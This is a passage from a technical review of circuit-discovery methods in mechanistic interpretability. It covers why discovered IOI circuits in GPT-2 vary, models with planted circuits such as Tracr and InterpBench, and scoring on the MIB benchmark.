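| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
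| IOI accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. The team got similar results on eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. When they repeated the IOI search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

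Other methods gave unstable circuits too. ACDC's result changed when Chen and colleagues altered the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, although that order should not matter. Its circuits averaged 353 edges, and only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. EAP returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

Their explanation is that the model's answer depends on a sum of many small contributions. Among tens of thousands of edges, a vast number of different subsets add up to nearly the same total, and the prediction stays the same as long as that total favours the right name by some margin. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits for the task. They still see value in circuit discovery, but think no one should present its result as the only mechanism.

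The overlap figure makes the circuits look more independent than they are, because it weights all edges equally and so hides the importance of the edges they share. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were enough to get over 90% of the IOI prompts right. From these, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing these three edges from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the team excluded the three edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the full task.

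Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the full model, it attends mostly to "Mary", the right answer, and normally lowers its logit, so it is surprising that the head can solve the task alone. It presumably does so because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once. With nothing reaching its query or key, the head should attend equally to every position, and it lowers the logit of each word it attends to, so it lowers the logit of "John" more. This accuracy measure only checks whether "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", so the circuit counts as correct even if its top prediction is an unrelated word.

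Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. They also found good circuits without the three edges when they treated each name order separately. But that may be because, with only one order, a circuit could succeed by copying the name in a fixed position.

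Circuits varied less under a stricter criterion. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained to match the model's whole output distribution with circuits trained only to prefer the right name. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when trained on the whole distribution and by 6.4% when trained only on the name. They think matching the whole distribution keeps edges that the task doesn't need. It may also rule out shortcuts such as counting, which get the name right but the rest of the prediction wrong. Under either explanation, circuits that overlap by only 34% still differ substantially.

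### A toy model with two routes

A sound method can find a circuit completely different from the one used as the answer key. Suppose a model has two routes to the output. Route A subtracts 2 from the logit of the last name mentioned. Route B subtracts 2 from a name's logit each time that name occurs. John is always the last name mentioned, and the table gives the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

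| Mentions of each name | Route A alone | Route B alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 2 | −2 | 0 |

On ordinary IOI sentences (the first row), either route alone is enough to produce the right answer. If the key happens to contain only route A and a new method finds only route B, each has missed half of the mechanism. The method's precision and recall are then both zero, even though the model uses route B on every prompt.

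This shows up in the logit difference, because each route alone produces 2 where the model produces 4. But if a later component limited the total to 2, each route alone would match the model exactly on ordinary sentences, and no measure of faithfulness on those sentences could rank one above the other.

Circuits can also differ when there is only one mechanism. For example, route A might send its signal to the output both directly and through an MLP that passes it on unchanged. One search could keep the direct edge and another the edges through the MLP. The two circuits would overlap only in part, but both would give 2 in every row of the table. Someone who saw only the diagrams might take them for two mechanisms, like A and B.

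### Different circuits that work alike

Makou and colleagues defend this second reading for a simpler task, in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue it with "D". They did not test GPT-2 or IOI. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran the search three times on each of five sets of prompts. Four of the sets each used words from a different frequency band in the training text, and the fifth was a control that mixed them.

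The circuits showed some signs of specialisation, but most of the variation between them was noise from the search. Circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. However, two runs on the same band could share as little as 38% of their edges in the largest model.

To see whether the circuits also worked differently, the team ran each one on the other bands' prompts. In the three middle-sized models, circuits kept between 83% and 97% accuracy when the team moved them between rarer and more common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common ones, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Transfer was weak in the smallest model, which is poor at the task.

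They also looked at the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits. When added to a core shared by all bands, these edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own, so they were hardly specific to that band. The shared core alone recovered at most 71% of the circuits' accuracy, but adding the edges found in most bands raised this to at least 99% in every model larger than the smallest. Swapping internal representations between prompts from different bands indicated that the representations were interchangeable.

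This negative result could mean that the tests cannot detect a real difference. To check, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue means the model should copy from the prompt and another means it should answer from memory. Ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and in those six the same tests found differences in both structure and function. The Pythia result still covers only connections between whole components. Two circuits that look interchangeable at that level could differ in the token positions or features they use, as Franco and colleagues report for head 9.9.

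Low overlap between circuits is compatible with one mechanism or several, and so is high accuracy on the prompts used in the search. A better test uses prompts on which two proposed mechanisms should give different answers, like the lower rows of the toy table. Another test swaps internal signals between prompts, because two circuits that carry the same variable should respond to the swap in the same way. A third removes the circuits from the model separately and then together. If they are real alternatives, performance should hold up when either is removed and drop when both are.

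Nainani and colleagues' repeated-name sentences would be a convenient test for the three-edge circuit in GPT-2. If the circuit works by counting, it should switch to "John" once "Mary" has appeared three times, whereas the full model still scores "Mary" higher by an average of 1.23. A rival circuit that reproduced the full model's drop in that margin, from 3.48 to 1.23, would be much harder to dismiss as a shortcut.

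## Models with planted circuits and benchmarks without an answer key

The rival IOI circuits in GPT-2 are hard to judge because nobody designed the model's internal computation, so there is no known correct circuit to compare them with. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by building models around circuits they chose beforehand, or by measuring how well a method's circuits reproduce a trained model's behaviour, which doesn't require knowing the correct circuit.

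### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An "elementwise" operation changes the value at each position separately and becomes an MLP. A "select-aggregate" operation averages the values at selected positions and becomes an attention head.

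The program that Miller and colleagues tested, which outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x", needs one operation of each kind. For "y, x, z, x, w", the MLP marks each "x" with a 1, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the head then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. List all the values each variable could take.
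3. Turn each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. The circuit is therefore known for certain, but the model is very unlike GPT-2. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that its variables never share directions, whereas researchers think features in trained models do. Tracr also leaves out the normalisation steps. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces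 variables to share them, but Gupta and colleagues object that the parts that were entirely zero remain zero.

### Training a model to follow a known algorithm

Gupta and colleagues instead train a network by gradient descent in a way that controls where each step of the algorithm happens. They start from interchange intervention training, a 2022 method by Geiger and others, which assigns each step to a component of the network. The method replaces a step's value in both the algorithm and the network with the value from another input, then penalises any difference between their outputs.

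That method never intervenes on the components without an assigned step, so it can miss interference from them. In a made-up example, component A should compute 3x + 2, while B adds 4x to the output and C subtracts 4x. The network gives the right answer and passes every test on A, because B and C cancel. But if the input is 5 and B's output is replaced with its output for an input of 1, the network's output falls from 17 to 1.

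The stricter version adds a penalty for this. Each round of training uses a base input and a source input:

1. Replace one step's value in the algorithm, and the matching component's activation in the network, with those from the source input. Penalise any difference in output.
2. Replace the activation of a component outside the planned circuit with its value from the source input. Penalise any departure from the right answer for the base input.
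3. Run the network normally on the base input and penalise wrong answers.

In later models, the team replaced a random half of the components outside the circuit at once. If only one were replaced, another could learn to take over for it, much as GPT-2's backup heads do.

InterpBench has 86 models with planted circuits, 85 based on RASP programs and one on IOI. They resemble ordinary trained networks more than Tracr's compiled models do. On one task, the KL divergence between an MLP's weights in a normally trained model and in the planted-circuit model was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model.

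The planted circuits are less certain than the compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with those from other prompts, as in training, had almost no effect. But in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Mean-ablating all the outside components at once left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the classification tasks. Training penalises outside components only when a replacement changes the answer, so they can still supply a constant that the rest of the network needs. The answer key is therefore reliable for methods that use activations from other prompts, but less so for methods that use zeros.

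### Results on the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of the models and calculated the area under the ROC curve for edges. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did best, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.10), and plain EAP did worst. ACDC significantly outperformed the original Subnetwork Probing, which masks nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. ACDC also significantly outperformed a version that masks edges (p = 0.03), but the difference was small, with ACDC scoring higher in only 54% of such comparisons.

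Plain EAP's poor result may come from how the team made the models. They found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. Such small gradients put gradient estimates at a disadvantage they may not have in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues call the collection a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such small models won't give faithful circuits in large ones. EAP is a counterexample because it later produced highly faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

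The planted IOI model has a circuit like GPT-2's, but much simpler. The model has six layers of four heads each, and its planted algorithm has three steps. A duplicate token step finds where the repeated name first occurred, an S-inhibition step passes on which name to avoid, and a name mover step raises the logits of all other names instead of copying one. The algorithm has no induction, negative or backup heads, and Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer instead of a single head. Doing well on this model therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the redundancy in GPT-2.

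The team measured this difference by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another IOI prompt. In the planted model, replacing a component in the circuit changed at least 48% of the answers, and replacing one outside it changed at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, replacing a component changed an average of 2.8% of the answers for the published circuit and 0.9% for everything else except the first MLP, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some in it. Replacing the first MLP changed 99.9% of the answers, though the IOI study did not include it in the circuit.

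### Scoring behaviour at many circuit sizes

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly works without an answer key. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding variables, such as the position of the repeated name, in a model's activations.

The benchmark's four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two extensively, and the team chose the other two because researchers had studied them less. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a model with a planted IOI circuit, which the team trained using Gupta and colleagues' method. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but no more than 10% on any other task, so the benchmark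 uses it only for IOI.

For each method, the team builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Everything outside the circuit receives its activation from a matched prompt, which for IOI replaces the second "John" with a third name. Faithfulness f is again 0 for the fully corrupted model and 1 for the intact one. With k as the share of edges in the circuit, the two scores are

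circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The following made-up example uses only four circuit sizes and joins the points with straight lines.

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
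| Method A, faithfulness | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Method B, faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Method A has the better CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, while Method B has the better CMD because its circuits stay closer to the model. The team therefore builds separate circuits for each metric, ranking edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD.

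Both scores give little weight to small circuits. The IOI key has 1,041 edges, about 3% of GPT-2 small's graph. If a method's circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it, its CMD would be about 0.03, as good as that of most leading methods.

### Results with and without the key

The planted model lets us compare the two approaches on the same task. Mueller and colleagues scored methods on this model by the area under the ROC curve, since they knew which edges were in its circuit. The labels in brackets show what the method substitutes for an edge's normal activation.

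| Method | Planted IOI circuit: area under ROC curve | GPT-2 small, IOI: CMD | GPT-2 small, IOI: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge (other prompt) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| EAP (other prompt) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP (optimal constant) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending each layer's activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
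| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Patching every edge performs best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can't predict the effect of removing many together. They don't say why this would matter so much more in the planted model.

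EAP with averages does slightly better on the planted circuit than EAP with another prompt's activations, but its CMD on GPT-2 is about ten times as large. The GPT-2 test uses another prompt's activations, so it favours methods that search with the same replacement. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between the planted result and CMD on GPT-2 is about −0.03, and leaving out full edge patching raises it to only about 0.35. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different measures, and there is only one planted model.

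Across the other models and tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average on both CMD and CPR. Plain EAP does better on the hard ARC questions in Llama, however, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22. In a 2025 competition built on the benchmark, three teams submitted eight circuit methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report notable gains from combining several methods and from regularisation, which constrains the search to avoid fitting noise.

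For IOI, the variable track still depends on the published circuit. Its baselines look for the subject's name and position in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, swap one of the two, and compare the resulting logit difference with the prediction of a simple sum like the one Wang and colleagues fitted. DAS had the lowest mean squared error, 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. These errors are still large, since 2.08 means a typical miss of about 1.4 in the logit difference. The best split by whole heads assigned the position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10, which the IOI study had not tried to separate.

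### Circuit Fingerprints

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use the benchmark to test a method that needs neither gradients nor interventions. They propose that an answer word, processed without any context, activates the same directions the model uses to produce it. On IOI, the method works as follows:

1. Run "Mary" and "John" through the model separately, and subtract their final residual streams to get a direction Δr.
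2. Run a clean and a corrupted prompt, and record the change Δo in each component's output.
3. Score the component by how far this change points towards the right answer:

score = Δo · (Wᵀ Δr) / |Δr|

4. Work back from the output, giving earlier components credit for what they supply to later ones.

Here Δo is the change before the component's output matrix W maps it into the residual stream. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method has a CMD of 0.06, while EAP and EAP-IG both have 0.03. Its CPR is 0.98, slightly above their 0.97. The higher CPR doesn't make its circuits better, because a circuit that scores above the full model raises both CPR and CMD.

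Mueller and colleagues reported a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG on the same task, so the studies' CPR figures aren't comparable. If no circuit scores higher than the full model, CPR and CMD add up to 1, as they do for both baselines in Saurez and colleagues' 2026 study. That study therefore probably calculated both scores from circuits ranked by absolute value.

The method's good CMD is weak evidence that it has found the published mechanism. The method considers only the final word, but nine of the 26 published heads act at earlier positions. Saurez and colleagues also group the duplicate token heads with the negative name movers as heads that suppress wrong answers, although the negative name movers suppress the right one. Mislabelling a head's role doesn't affect the CMD, because the score depends only on which edges are in the circuit.

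### What each kind of test can check

| | Published GPT-2 circuit | Planted circuit | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the answer | People inferred it from experiments | Its makers set it, but it holds best under the interventions used in training | No answer key; different circuits can score equally well |
| Realism | A language model trained on ordinary text | A tiny network that runs one algorithm | Language models of up to 8 billion parameters |
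| Memorisation | Language models can recite the IOI circuit | The labels are public, but anyone can train a new model | New prompts, but the same GPT-2 circuit |
| What components do | A role for each head, sometimes doubtful | A known step for each component in the circuit | Nothing in the circuit track; chosen variables in the other |

A planted circuit is the best of the three for checking whether a method misses components or adds wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues included one because they couldn't measure completeness automatically in the other models. Planted circuits can also test explanations, as Khan and colleagues did with their agents, whereas MIB's circuit track scores only the choice of components.

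Memorisation can affect tests of agents built on language models, but not tests of ACDC. An agent may have learned about the IOI study in training, as Haklay and colleagues found with Claude. MIB's private test set contains names and objects that aren't in its public data, which guards against tuning a method to particular words. It would not stop an agent from submitting edges it had memorised from the published circuit, and those edges might well score highly.

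The published GPT-2 circuits remain useful because they describe roles in a model that learned from ordinary text. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the IOI circuit the "closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model". Its reasons are the manual search and the detailed account of positions, roles and groups of heads. It also warns that other models and tasks may not divide so neatly into groups.

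### Whether the rankings agree

Few methods have been through all three kinds of test, and the results agree only in part.

| Comparison | Published GPT-2 circuits | Planted circuits | Behaviour on GPT-2 IOI (MIB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and Subnetwork Probing | ACDC slightly ahead at its best settings | ACDC clearly ahead | Not tested |
| EAP-IG and EAP | About equal on IOI edges; EAP-IG ahead on greater-than | EAP-IG far ahead on 16 models; mixed on planted IOI | Equal on CMD; EAP-IG ahead on CPR |
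| ACDC and EAP | EAP ahead in the 2023 study by Syed, Rager and Conmy | ACDC far ahead | ACDC not tested |

EAP-IG usually does as well as EAP or better on more than one kind of test. The order of ACDC and EAP reverses between the GPT-2 circuits and the planted ones, possibly because the planted models have small gradients. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scoring method, researchers would have to run the same methods on one model and score them in more than one way. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes such an experiment, which runs six algorithms, among them ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and IBCircuit, on IOI in GPT-2 small and scores each by patching, ablation and overlap with the published heads.
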